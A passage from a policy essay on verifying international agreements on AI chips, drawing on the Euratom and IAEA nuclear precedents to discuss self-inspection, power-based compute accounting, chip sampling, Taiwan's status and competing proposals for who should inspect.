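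The IAEA already existed in the 1960s, so the United States and the Soviet Union could argue about how far it should check Euratom. No worldwide body has authority to inspect AI chips, but a bloc could still begin inspecting itself without one. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had all grown out of weaker ones, so a limited chip inspectorate might make a later treaty easier.

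Starting with self-inspection also risks a long delay before outsiders check the work. In 1958 Euratom promised to consult about handing inspection to the IAEA but set no date, and the IAEA did not begin checking Euratom's work under the NPT until 1977. A bloc that wanted its inspectorate to support a future treaty could agree from the start to admit outside inspectors by a fixed date or when the treaty came into force.

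#### A chip's use can change without its moving

An inspector can find every chip in its proper place and still miss a forbidden use. The owner may have trained a prohibited model on chips that were declared to be answering customers' questions. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an operator secretly using a reactor to make plutonium from undeclared uranium. Inspectors guard against this partly by checking the reactor's power.

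*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check for chips. Sensors would measure a data centre's electricity use, and inspectors could use the readings to estimate how much computing it had done. The owner's declared work should add up to roughly the same amount.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its electricity use suggests that they were busy 90 per cent of the time over thirty days. That is 6.48 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 5 million, the remaining 1.48 million is enough to run about 2,000 chips for the whole month. An estimate accurate to 5 per cent could be off by only about 0.32 million chip-hours, so the owner would still have to explain most of the gap.

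Inspectors would also have to rerun some of the declared work to verify its description. Electricity use alone does not distinguish a prohibited training run from a large weather simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors could also sample the chips' memories. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. If a training run used 10 per cent of the chips and half of those held a fingerprint from it, an inspector would have a 5 per cent chance of finding evidence on a randomly chosen chip. He would need to check 59 chips for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run. This method also depends on a complete register, because he cannot sample a chip he does not know about.

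Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how people use chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices to monitor network traffic or physical signals such as power. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. These human methods could start soonest, but cheats could probably evade the technical ones until engineers solve several problems.

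Ansari likewise finds that the technical tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that built-in controls would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Even with good records of a training run, inspectors would not know what the finished model could do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that an inspector can verify physical material without being as capable as the people he inspects, but cannot judge AI capabilities in the same way. Euratom is therefore a better precedent for rules on how many chips someone has than for rules on what an AI system may be able to do.

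#### Taiwan's legal status

Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, but China claims the island and few governments recognise it as a state. Beijing would almost certainly refuse a treaty that listed Taiwan as a full member of an inspectorate. But without access to TSMC, nobody could be confident that the register was complete.

The IAEA faced a similar problem when it stopped recognising Taipei as China's representative in 1971, but it continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants under agreements that also involved the United States. A chip treaty might obtain access through a contract with TSMC or an arrangement between unofficial representatives, much as the NPT's negotiators allowed for Euratom without naming it. This would be harder with chips, because Taiwan's factories are central to the system and inspectors would need to visit them often.

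For an agreement among allies, Taiwan's status is less of an obstacle. The United States already deals with Taiwan through unofficial offices.

#### The United States would be inspecting itself

In 1958 the United States judged Euratom from outside, but it would be the leading member of a chip bloc because it is home to Nvidia and several of the largest owners of AI chips. If American data centres were exempt, the allies could fairly complain of unequal treatment, and the inspectorate could tell China nothing about the country China most wanted to check.

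Johnson's 1967 offer to open American civil nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those tied to national security, is a useful precedent. Washington would probably demand the same exclusion for chips. But the same data centre can serve both a bank and the Defense Department, so a broad exemption could hide a large part of the country's computing power. The government could instead keep secret work in separate facilities and let inspectors count the chips going in and out. Outsiders would then know how much computing power those facilities held, but not how it was used.

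### Who should verify

Published proposals differ mainly in who they expect will rely on the results. Avellar and Grunewald want to help the American government enforce its export controls. They would give the work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporters, or private auditors accredited by the Bureau, although no accreditation system exists yet. An exporter benefits from finding its customers honest, so an accredited auditor is the better choice if the exporter cannot easily replace the auditor. Avellar and Grunewald expect the same methods to be useful for international agreements, but China would be unlikely to trust auditors approved by an American agency.

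*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an arrangement closer to the Euratom model, in which countries in a coalition share a verification authority and accept each other's cryptographic evidence. A chip's signed record of its work is useful to a foreign government only if that government trusts whoever checks the signature. A shared authority could provide that trust among members, but, like Euratom in 1958, it would do less to reassure governments outside the coalition.

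Belfield also proposes that an international agency check compliance with safety rules, and that its members refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries it has not found compliant. He compares this with the NPT's restrictions on nuclear exports. The agency he considers likely, made up of the United States and its allies, would have real influence over chip buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia, but less over the United States, its most powerful member and a major supplier.

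Scher and colleagues assume the opposite, that the main parties will not trust each other. A joint technical body would coordinate verification, but the United States and China would also each check independently. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods a country can use alone, such as satellites and financial intelligence, from those that need the other side's permission, such as visits to data centres and chip factories. China could use the first kind to check a chip bloc's reports, but it would still need inspections to find smaller sites or confirm a factory's output.

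Other proposals give the task to third parties. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a campaign called the Global Call wants evaluators independent of AI developers to test systems before release, with support from an international auditing body. Independent evaluators already do some of this work, but developers grant access voluntarily and often allow them only days. Euratom's inspectors had a stronger position because companies could not legally refuse them entry.

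The European think tank CFG proposes that Europe develop verification technology and offer it as an international broker. Beijing might not see Europe as neutral, given that the European Union has joined Pax Silica and the Netherlands restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China.

The choice that most resembles the old dispute over Euratom is between two kinds of worldwide agency. Belfield proposes one that would monitor companies and data centres directly, and contrasts it with a plan by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Under the second plan, outsiders would mainly judge whether the bloc's own system was sound. The Soviet Union would not accept a check of Euratom's paperwork in 1967, and China would probably want its own people, or an agency it helped to govern, to go into the factories and choose which chips to test.
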